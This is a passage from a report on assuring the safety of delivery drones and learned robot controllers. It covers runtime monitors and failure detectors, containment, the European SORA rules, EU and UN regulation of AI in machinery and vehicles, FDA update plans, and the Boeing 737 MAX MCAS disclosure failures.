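In the corridor example, the planner and the monitor might both use the same satellite navigation receiver. If the receiver's position is wrong by 40 metres, the planner can fly the drone into a house while the monitor calculates that it is in the middle of the corridor. If *r* is the original failure rate, *s* the share of failures that come from the shared sensor, and *m* the share of other failures that the monitor misses, then

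remaining failure rate = *r* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

| Share of failures from the shared sensor | Remaining dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| None | One per 100,000 hours |
| 1% | About one per 50,000 hours |
| 10% | About one per 9,200 hours |

If the monitor cannot catch 10% of failures, the remaining failure rate is about eleven times higher than if there were none it was unable to catch. Improving the monitor's performance on the other failures hardly helps, because catching all of them would still leave one failure per 10,000 hours. A manufacturer that tested the monitor only with faults in the planner could honestly measure a 99% catch rate and never notice the problem.

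In Safe-ROS, the navigation software and the safety program share a lidar and a computer. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should separate the two programs. They wrote them in different programming languages, which protects somewhat against coding errors but not against a false lidar reading. Amazon's MK30 may have had the same problem in December 2024.

A second sensor of the same type may not be enough, because interference can disable two satellite receivers as easily as one. A camera or a motion sensor would fail for different reasons. Assessors can test the monitor's independence by feeding the main controller false sensor data and seeing whether the monitor still intervenes.

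### Detectors for learned robots

Engineers can define the edge of a corridor in numbers, but they cannot define the moment when a robot arm starts to misunderstand its task. Researchers therefore train detectors to recognise trouble. Some measure how much the current input differs from the training data. These can warn of a scene that nobody prepared for, but unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A drone might abandon a delivery because of an unusual red roof, then fly into a thin cable without a warning because the scene looks familiar.

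Other detectors try to predict failure directly. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) improves an earlier detector called SAFE, which reads the internal state of a vision-language-action model while the robot works. A small network turns this state into a risk score at each moment, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold calculated from successful runs. Because a threshold from familiar scenes can be wrong for new ones, *SAFECAST* adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, both to train the network and to set the threshold.

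They tested the detectors on a real robot arm controlled by two models, π0 and π0-FAST. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and each score below is an average over a range of thresholds.

| Model controlling the arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

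SAFECAST was better than SAFE, but with π0 it scored worse than an alarm that is always on. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, judging by the scores, about 58% of the π0 runs failed, so a constant alarm was usually right. A constant alarm would be useless on a machine that rarely fails. More worryingly, at a setting meant to keep false alarms rare, SAFECAST scored only 0.30 with π0, so it must have missed more than half of the failures.

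Rajaprakash and colleagues plot detections against false alarms and report the area under the curve, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. They measured the area only over the thresholds they tried, so the usual rule that 0.5 means guessing does not apply. They do not list false-alarm rates, but their simulation results allow an estimate. At a cautious setting where the detectors caught nearly all of π0's failures, the scores imply false alarms on about 27% of successful runs with SAFE and 13% with SAFECAST.

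A 13% false alarm rate would be unworkable for a drone operator. If one flight in 10,000 were heading for a crash, there would be about 1,300 false alarms for each real one.

The detector can also have hidden weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that it may do worse when conditions change in ways its training did not include. Training it on more kinds of change does not necessarily help, because adding changes in lighting, table surface and grammar generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

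Schopferer and colleagues suggest a more modest use of monitoring, to check that a learned component operates only in conditions that suit it, such as daylight or certain phases of flight. A clock or light sensor can do this much more reliably than a network can estimate its own uncertainty. But this check protects people only from conditions that somebody has thought to exclude.

### Making a crash less harmful

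Some failures happen too suddenly for any monitor to catch in time. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that household robots will fail without warning and plan their movements accordingly. For each position, their method multiplies the chance that a failure there would harm a person or object by the severity of the harm, then adds the result to the movement's ordinary penalty. A robot carrying hot water past someone would hold the bottle on the side away from that person. The researchers study this in simulation. By the same reasoning, a drone would fly along a river instead of over a playground, even if the river route were longer.

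Speed and weight limits reduce the force of a crash. Halving a drone's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, and halving its weight cuts that energy in half. A parachute slows the fall, but it needs time to open, so it may not help a drone 10 metres above a backyard. A drone under a parachute can also drift in the wind. Regulators should want a demonstration that the parachute works, although the FAA did not require one for the MK27-2.

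A simple formula combines these measures:

deaths per flight hour = loss-of-control rate × people per square metre × lethal area × chance of death if hit

The lethal area is the ground, in square metres, within which the falling drone would strike a person. Suppose a drone loses control 0.0001 times per hour over a suburb with 0.001 people per square metre, or 1,000 per square kilometre. If the lethal area is 10 square metres and half of those hit would die, the expected death rate is 0.0000005 per flight hour, or 5 per 10 million flight hours.

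A better route reduces the second number, and a lighter or slower drone reduces the last two. The first number is the hardest to establish. A 360-hour test without a failure gives an upper limit of one failure in 120 hours. If every failure were a loss of control, that limit would mean one death in 24,000 hours.

Multiplying averages also assumes that the drone is no more likely to fail where there are more people. Suppose 90% of its losses of control happen during deliveries, when the population density below is ten times higher. Expected deaths are then about nine times higher at the same loss-of-control rate.

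### How SORA sets safety demands in Europe

Europe builds this logic into the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full certification. An international group of aviation authorities developed it. According to EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the current version, SORA 2.5, should simplify the process and make its use more consistent while keeping safety high. SORA 2.5 describes population density in numbers instead of words, but EASA says the ground risk model has not changed.

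EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in September 2025 but left the SORA 2.0 material in force (EASA, 2025). National authorities then managed the changeover. Civil Aviation Authority Norway, for example, allowed new applications under SORA 2.0 until 31 March 2026 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025).

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Applicants look up a ground risk class from the drone's size, top speed and the highest population density under its flight area, so they do not have to calculate the death rate themselves. They then subtract points for protective measures, and each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The final class and the risk of hitting other aircraft together determine an assurance level from I to VI. At higher levels, the drone must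 lose control less often and the applicant must provide stronger evidence.

A drone with the size and speed of the MK27-2 has a ground risk class of 6 when it flies over a suburb with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre. If few other aircraft fly nearby, the credit for a parachute makes a large difference.

| Parachute credit | Final ground risk class | Assurance level | How the applicant shows that the design is safe |
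|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | EASA type certificate |
| 1 point | 5 | IV | EASA design verification report |
| 2 points | 4 | III | The authority may accept the designer's declaration, but EASA must verify the parachute |

At levels V and VI, the designer must follow a recognised development method for software whose errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. At level III, SORA requires a hazard assessment and a design review, but has no such general requirement for software. With the parachute, EASA therefore scrutinises the software less and the parachute more. This is reasonable if the parachute works when the software fails.

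The formula shows why SORA allows the exchange. EASA's guidance implies a limit of about one loss of control per 1,000 hours at level III. With the lethal area and chance of death used above, a drone at that limit without a parachute would cause about 25 deaths per million hours over this suburb. A parachute that reduced the risk a hundredfold would lower this to 0.25, which meets the target.

Applicants can also use failure-free test flights as evidence that they meet some of SORA's requirements. EASA asks for at least 30 hours at level I, 300 at level II and 3,000 at level III, using the rule of three, and considers the approach infeasible above level III. The flights must represent the planned operation, including its limits. An operator with 3,000 safe hours over areas with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre can also use them to seek approval for areas with up to 5,000. It must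 then show that the denser areas bring no new hazards, or that it has dealt with any they do bring. This is sensible, but it works only if somebody notices the new hazards, such as more overhead cables.

SORA treats an escape from the approved area separately. A ground buffer surrounds the flight area and, in the simplest case, is as wide as the drone's maximum flying height. Far more people may be beyond the buffer. At the medium and high levels of containment, no single failure of the drone or of an outside service may take the drone past the buffer. Because EASA, like the FAA, does not count software errors as failures, designers must also follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could directly send the drone past the buffer. EASA's examples of suitable protection include an independent system that ends the flight when the drone leaves its area.

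These demands are stricter for drones with weaker evidence. A drone of this size at level II needs medium containment to fly over fields beside a city with 20,000 people per square kilometre, where buildings shelter most people. At level III, low containment would usually be enough.

### Whether containment can replace inspection

Schopferer and colleagues argue that certifiable monitors could make learned software easier to verify and speed up its safe use. Some people might go further and say that nobody needs to inspect the software that flies the drone if a trusted system keeps the drone contained.

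An independent system that cuts a drone's motors at the boundary of its permitted flight area works however many hidden weaknesses the main software has. Engineers can test this containment system much more thoroughly than a neural network, and the test results stay valid when the manufacturer updates the network, provided the update cannot affect the containment system. If the drone flies over empty fields and the only serious danger is that it might reach a town, it makes sense to inspect the containment system closely and the main software lightly.

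But a boundary protects only the people outside it. As far as is known, Amazon's drones hit the crane, the cables and the apartment building in places where they were allowed to fly, so a boundary monitor would not have intervened. To prevent those collisions, a monitor would have to detect cranes and cables, which requires good sensors and perhaps learned software. That brings back the problem containment was supposed to avoid.

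SORA requires inspection of the software that containment depends on and sets separate requirements for safety inside the flight area, so it does not support the stronger claim either. Containment can narrow what a regulator has to inspect, but only after the applicant shows which dangers containment covers.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback is safe only if it leaves the machine in a safe state. Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping a robot does not guarantee safety, particularly if it stops near a hazard. A drone has even fewer safe places to stop. Hovering drains its battery, and an immediate landing may put it on a motorway. In February 2025, an MK30 hit a cart when it descended to avoid another drone. Stopping the propellers is safe only on the ground, and doing so in flight brought down two MK30s in December 2024.

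A safety monitor's false alarms can cause deaths as well as delays. EASA counts an unplanned termination of a flight as a loss of control, even inside the approved area. Suppose a drone loses control once in 10,000 hours, and a new monitor wrongly cuts its motors once in 5,000 hours. Unless the monitor cuts the motors only over empty ground, it triples the expected number of deaths if it prevents none of the original failures, and doubles it even if it prevents them all.

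It is usually better for the drone to try gentler actions first, such as slowing down, hovering or returning to a reserved landing site, and to cut its motors only if it is about to reach people outside the buffer. SORA similarly distinguishes contingency procedures, which are meant to restore normal flight or end it safely, from emergency procedures, which apply once control is lost.

These fallback actions also have to work when several drones need them at once, as in the September 2024 collision over a shared landing pad. An operator could give each drone its own emergency site and test them with the whole fleet in the air.

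## Rules that examine more than the failure rate

A containment system can reduce the amount of software a regulator has to inspect, but the software that keeps a drone away from cables, cranes and people inside its permitted area still needs checking. Much of that software is learned from data, and since 2023 regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States have written rules on how developers build or check such software, or may later change it. Most of these rules either don't cover delivery drones or had not taken effect by December 2026. They are still worth comparing with D&R testing because each requires evidence that a clean flight record doesn't contain.

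### Learning assurance for aircraft

DO-178C depends on written requirements, which engineers cannot write precisely for a network that recognises people. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which checks the data and the training process as well as the finished network. It developed this approach in papers such as *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data or training process.

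For a delivery drone that has to spot people before it descends, the developer's work would look roughly like this:

1. Define the approved operating conditions, including the heights, light, weather and ground surfaces in which the drone will look for people.
2. Collect images that represent those conditions, label them correctly, record where they came from, and keep the test images independent of the training images.
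3. Train the network and keep a record of each version.
4. Verify that it also works on new images and on disturbed ones, in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions.
5. Explain its purpose, assumptions and limits in enough detail for the pilot and the regulator.

After release, the operator would watch for falling performance and for images that differ from the training data.

The second and fourth steps can take a lot of data. Suppose the developer names four conditions (height, sun angle, cloud and ground surface) and divides each into five ranges, which gives 625 combinations. By the rule of three, it takes 300 images without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1% of people in one combination, so testing all 625 would take 187,500 images. The developer could instead cover every pair of ranges from different conditions, such as low sun with wet ground.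 A set of 25 well-chosen combinations includes every such pair once, so 7,500 images would be enough.

This smaller plan would almost certainly expose a network that fails half the time in low sun over wet ground, but it could miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together. Both plans would probably miss a weakness that depends on something the developer never listed. For example, if nobody thought of wet ground, the developer could carry out all five steps correctly using only photographs of dry ground.

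In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). Organisations would have to define each AI system's operating conditions and use data that accurately represent those conditions, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not let safety-related systems learn in service. Developers would retrain them offline and release each new version through a documented change process.

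The proposal was not yet law in late 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would build the general requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September paper mentions only the first. EASA expects its AI rules to affect drone manufacturers, among others, but it is unclear how much of the first proposal would fit a delivery drone. The first proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). At Level 3, people have little or no real-time involvement, and a drone whose pilot supervises 19 others could arguably belong there. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error, and it took comments until 12 August.

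Industry is writing a standard to go with these rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its main document, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. It could do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September that year. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. A companion document on trial-and-error learning has a target date of June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

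The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose reasoning people cannot follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude most networks that interpret camera images. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* acknowledges that it may not always be possible to explain such systems well enough, and that developers may then have to address the remaining risk in another way. For a drone, the obvious options are a runtime monitor and a simple fallback controller.

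### Robots under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 to robot arms, warehouse robots and most other machines with moving parts. It excludes aircraft and most road vehicles, so it does not cover delivery drones, although it may cover machinery mounted on them.

Manufacturers must identify hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and design the machine to remove or reduce them. They must also ensure that errors in the control system's logic don't lead to hazardous situations. These duties are broader than a criterion that counts only broken parts. But the Regulation sets no failure rate for judging whether a manufacturer has succeeded. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible.

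Who assesses a robot depends on whether its learned part performs a safety function. If a warehouse robot uses a learned camera system to stop when somebody comes near, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to assess products), but only for the camera system. If the robot instead has a learned route planner and uses a conventional laser scanner to stop near people, the manufacturer can normally assess the whole robot itself.

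This division is sensible if the scanner protects people from everything the planner might do, but it may not. If the planner takes a corner too fast with a tall load, boxes could fall on someone standing outside the scanner's field. The manufacturer's risk assessment should cover falling loads, but no outsider has to check whether it does.

There is also a dispute over which systems count as learned. The rule for outside assessment covers safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the Regulation doesn't define. Many networks stop learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company that would gain work from a wide definition, argues that they should count anyway, because training has already made them complex and unpredictable. The Regulation's recitals give some support to both sides. They list dependence on data and opacity among the reasons for outside assessment, and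 both apply to a network that no longer learns. But they exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out programmed functions.

The European Commission is writing a guide that could settle this, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions as of October 2026. Some manufacturers may therefore have no official answer by January on whether they need a notified body.

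On 5 November, the Commission's expert group did approve a chapter on mobile machines that could touch live overhead power lines. The Regulation names this hazard, so manufacturers have to consider it even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Naming a hazard in law is a simple protection against weaknesses that nobody looks for, but legislators usually learn which hazards to name from accidents.

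After a sale, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change counts as one only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. If a planned update made a robot's camera system miss people who are crouching, the update would not be a substantial modification, however dangerous it was, because the manufacturer planned it. The original risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseen updates, but a manufacturer that plans to retrain a network may not know which abilities the network will lose.

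Manufacturers must also make it possible to log safety software versions for five years after installation and to keep data on the software's safety decisions for one year. These records could help investigators work out which update caused an accident.

### How far the AI Act reaches drones and robots

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

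Most of these duties will not fall directly on manufacturers of drones or industrial robots on either date. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's start date has not changed, as Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* points out. For up to 18 months, notified bodies may therefore assess learned safety functions before the detailed AI requirements exist.

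For drones, the Act works through aviation law. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it has room to adapt them to aviation. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. AI intended solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as performing a safety function. The provider decides what the system is intended for, so a drone manufacturer might describe a learned route planner as a way to save battery power. The definition also includes any component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, so a planner that steers a drone into a cable should still qualify. But a lawyer could argue that the planner did not malfunction, because it did exactly what its training had produced. A failure-rate criterion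 has the same problem when it counts broken parts but leaves out design errors.

### Driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars have gone furthest in replacing fixed tests with a wider examination. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", a standard quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

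A manufacturer that wants approval has to provide four kinds of evidence:

- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and learning from incidents
- a safety case for the driving system
- results from simulations, test tracks and public roads
- monitoring and reports once the cars are in service

Auditors check the safety management system, which must cover the whole life of the driving system. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible, as UN News (2026) reports. A similar rule for drones would address a simulator that draws cables too thick.

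The forum chose this balance deliberately. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict pass/fail tests. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, takes the same approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each participating country would have to put the regulation into effect through its own rulemaking.

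Manufacturers can prepare for fixed tests, so a car that passes 50 published scenarios may be no better at others. A safety case can cover any situation, but it gives the approval authority more to judge. The result depends heavily on whether the authority applies the standard of a careful driver overall or in each situation. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, so they might well meet the standard overall. They would not have met it at stopped school buses in autumn 2025, because a careful driver stops and waits. An authority that looked only at the overall comparison could have approved them.

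Reports from service might then have revealed the problem, but only if they covered traffic violations as well as crashes.

Britain is building a similar system under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. As Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains, a vehicle goes through type approval, which checks it against technical standards, and then authorisation, which checks whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver. Regulators continue to oversee it in use. In June 2026, the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put forward draft safety principles for consultation. The ten principles are meant to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the full system should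 be in place in the second half of 2027.

Ministers must apply the principles when they consider an authorisation and again each year after approval, when they assess the vehicles' performance (UK government's *Automated Vehicles*). If the annual assessment consists mainly of national totals, it will hide rare situations, as Waymo's overall crash figures did. The number of errors per encounter with a level crossing or school gate would be much more useful.

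### Approving updates in advance

Updates are a problem for every regime that approves a particular version of a machine. Manufacturers may delay safety fixes if every update needs a new application, but if no update needs one, the approved version of the software may soon be out of use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a compromise called a predetermined change control plan.

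The manufacturer submits the plan with its first application for the device. The plan contains the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and validate them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). Some changes still need a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. As guidance, it doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

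A drone regulator could use the same idea. The plan might let a manufacturer retrain its cable detector whenever it had new photographs, as long as each version passed agreed tests in every listed combination of light and background. It would not let the manufacturer raise the drone's top speed or rely on one height sensor instead of two. The manufacturer would have to set the pass mark before it knew the results, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

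However, repeated use weakens the tests. Suppose a new version may go into service if it finds every cable in 300 photographs. A version that misses 1% of cables has about a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer submits a version this bad every month, each time with new photographs, the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 45%. Using the same 300 photographs every month would be worse, because engineers would learn which ones the detector gets wrong and could train it on similar scenes. The plan should require new photographs for each test and limit how often the manufacturer can try again.

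It also protects only against side effects that somebody foresaw. Before the MK30 shutdowns of December 2024, the manufacturer might have listed only ordinary accuracy tests for changes to the height-sensing software. A sensible plan written after the shutdowns would require flights in rain and dust whenever that software changed.

### Paperwork and safety

All these regimes depend heavily on documents, and a company can write excellent documents about an unsafe machine. A safety management system may record that engineers held monthly hazard meetings without showing that they found any hazards. Littlewood and Strigini make a related criticism when they object to approving software without a probabilistic argument.

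The best evidence for process rules in this field comes from airliners. Rushby found that flight software fails because of wrong requirements rather than programming errors, which suggests that careful checking of code works. But such checking doesn't prevent wrong requirements, since the developers wrote them even though they had followed the process. The evidence is also indirect, because there is no comparable group of airliners whose software was written without these rules.

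Waymo's school-bus fault is mixed evidence about monitoring vehicles in service. The company sent out a fix within two months of the first recorded violation, and would probably have taken longer without monitoring. But the faulty software had already passed whatever checks Waymo made before releasing it, and violations continued after the fix.

In the argument over the Digital Omnibus, one side was mostly concerned with cost and the other with safety. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that ending double assessment of machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. That is a large sum for a small robot maker, and money it spends on duplicate forms can't go to testing. But this is an interested party's estimate of cost, and it doesn't show that the second assessment would have found nothing. Social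 Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI is taking over protective functions from mechanical safeguards, so workers could be seriously injured or killed if it fails. This is a good reason to examine the AI closely, but not necessarily under two laws. The Omnibus requires protection under the Machinery Regulation to be consistent with the AI Act, but whether it will be depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

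The EASA, UN and British rules are too new to have an accident record. Regulators could get some evidence sooner by giving assessors the files of machines with known weaknesses and counting how many of the weaknesses they find. Assessors would probably miss many that appear only in conditions the files don't cover, and such weaknesses could get past most of these rules.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | After an update | How an unexamined weakness could still get through |
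|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA learning assurance | Proposed | Aviation authorities | Developer follows a documented change process | Developer leaves a condition out of the operating conditions, so the data omit it too |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Notified body for self-evolving safety functions; usually the manufacturer for the rest | New assessment only after a substantial modification | The weakness is in a learned function that has no safety role on paper |
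| EU AI Act, for drones and machinery | Works through aviation and machinery law; AI requirements for machinery due by 2 August 2028 | Aviation and machinery assessors | Depends on the rules for each sector | The machine goes on sale before those rules exist |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted June 2026 | National approval authorities | Safety management and monitoring continue | The safety case omits a situation, and errors there cause no reportable event |
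| British Automated Vehicles Act | In law; full system due in the second half of 2027 | Government | Oversight in use and a yearly assessment | The situation is too rare to affect the yearly figures |
| FDA change control plan | In use for medical devices | FDA approves the plan; manufacturer tests each update | No new application if the change is within the plan | The update makes the device worse in a condition that the agreed tests leave out |

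## What a developer must disclose and answer for

Under all these rules, assessors depend on the developer to tell them how a machine works and how it might fail. A developer can meet every requirement while its engineers know, or suspect, that nobody has examined something important. The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes within five months that killed 346 people. The comparison with drones is imperfect because the aircraft had two pilots on board and its flight controls did not use machine learning. However, investigators published a great deal of Boeing's internal correspondence, which rarely happens with drones.

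### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the airplane meets the air. If the pilots countered MCAS with their trim switches and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

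Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). That is two classes below "catastrophic". If Boeing had classed it as "catastrophic", it would have found it hard to justify relying on one sensor at a time, because the FAA has a rule against single failures that lead to catastrophe.

The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. It made the same assumptions for all its models. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, but the NTSB criticised the guidance for giving no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots.

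Boeing checked the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. In a real airplane, that reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in service would therefore face several confusing problems instead of the one fairly clear problem in the simulator. A drone manufacturer would make a similar mistake if it tested a fallback controller by switching GPS off but never by giving the controller a false position.

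The untested case occurred on both fatal flights. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the airplane crashed. On 10 March 2019, the difference between the two sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX reached 59 degrees, and MCAS activated four times.

### Questions that nobody tested

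Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from the *Final Committee Report* that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in 2020.

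Investigators disagree about whether Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated it again in a simulator and its classification stayed the same. The House staff found that Boeing neither re-evaluated the system nor analysed the effects of single and multiple failures. Both accounts could be largely right if the pilots repeated the earlier exercise but nobody went back to examine what might trigger MCAS.

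Boeing employees asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect it. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. An engineer also asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but recognised that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the airplane badly out of trim. According to HeraldNet, Boeing's engineers and test pilots concluded that repeated activation would be no worse than a single activation.

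These were only suspicions of a defect, but a simulator session with a false sensor reading could have checked all the answers. The chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 change, later told House staff that he hadn't known MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing also had a safer design available. On a military tanker it had built earlier, MCAS used at least two sensors, activated only once each time, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

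### What Boeing told the FAA

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted a typical reaction time of about four seconds. It recorded the slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. House staff found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and Boeing said it wasn't required to.

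One slow response shows how much the analysis depended on a few seconds, though not that most pilots would be too slow. Suppose a sensor fault triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in 100 responds too slowly. The airplane then crashes from this cause once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be too slow. By the rule of three, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 successful simulator trials with different crews to show this with 95% confidence, which would have been much harder than adding a second sensor.

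Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, and Southwest had 200 firm orders. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful, and the House staff couldn't determine whether the Boeing pilot knew.

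Boeing says it told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The FAA therefore had some knowledge of the change. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS changed. The panel also blamed the FAA for "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

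According to a draft that House staff saw, the FAA reviewed MCAS after the Lion Air crash and found gaps in what Boeing had told it, but no "noncompliances". If the FAA was right that there were none, the rules allowed Boeing to withhold the test result most relevant to its main assumption. The House staff called this a strong argument for a disclosure requirement.

Boeing also withheld knowledge of a more definite problem in another part of the MAX. In August 2017, it discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the airplanes. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and didn't tell the FAA or airlines about the problem until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's acting head said that safety rules didn't require the alert, but that Boeing had to deliver it working because it was part of the approved design. Boeing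 could have reported this problem without any further investigation.

### The criminal case

In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The charge concerned deception, not the failure to test a false sensor reading. Boeing admitted responsibility and the department agreed to defer prosecution, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In May 2024, the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

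A plea deal then failed because Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it. According to Fortune (2025), the Justice Department agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute, arguing that a trial verdict might spare Boeing further punishment. The $1.1 billion agreement included fines and compensation for families, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025).

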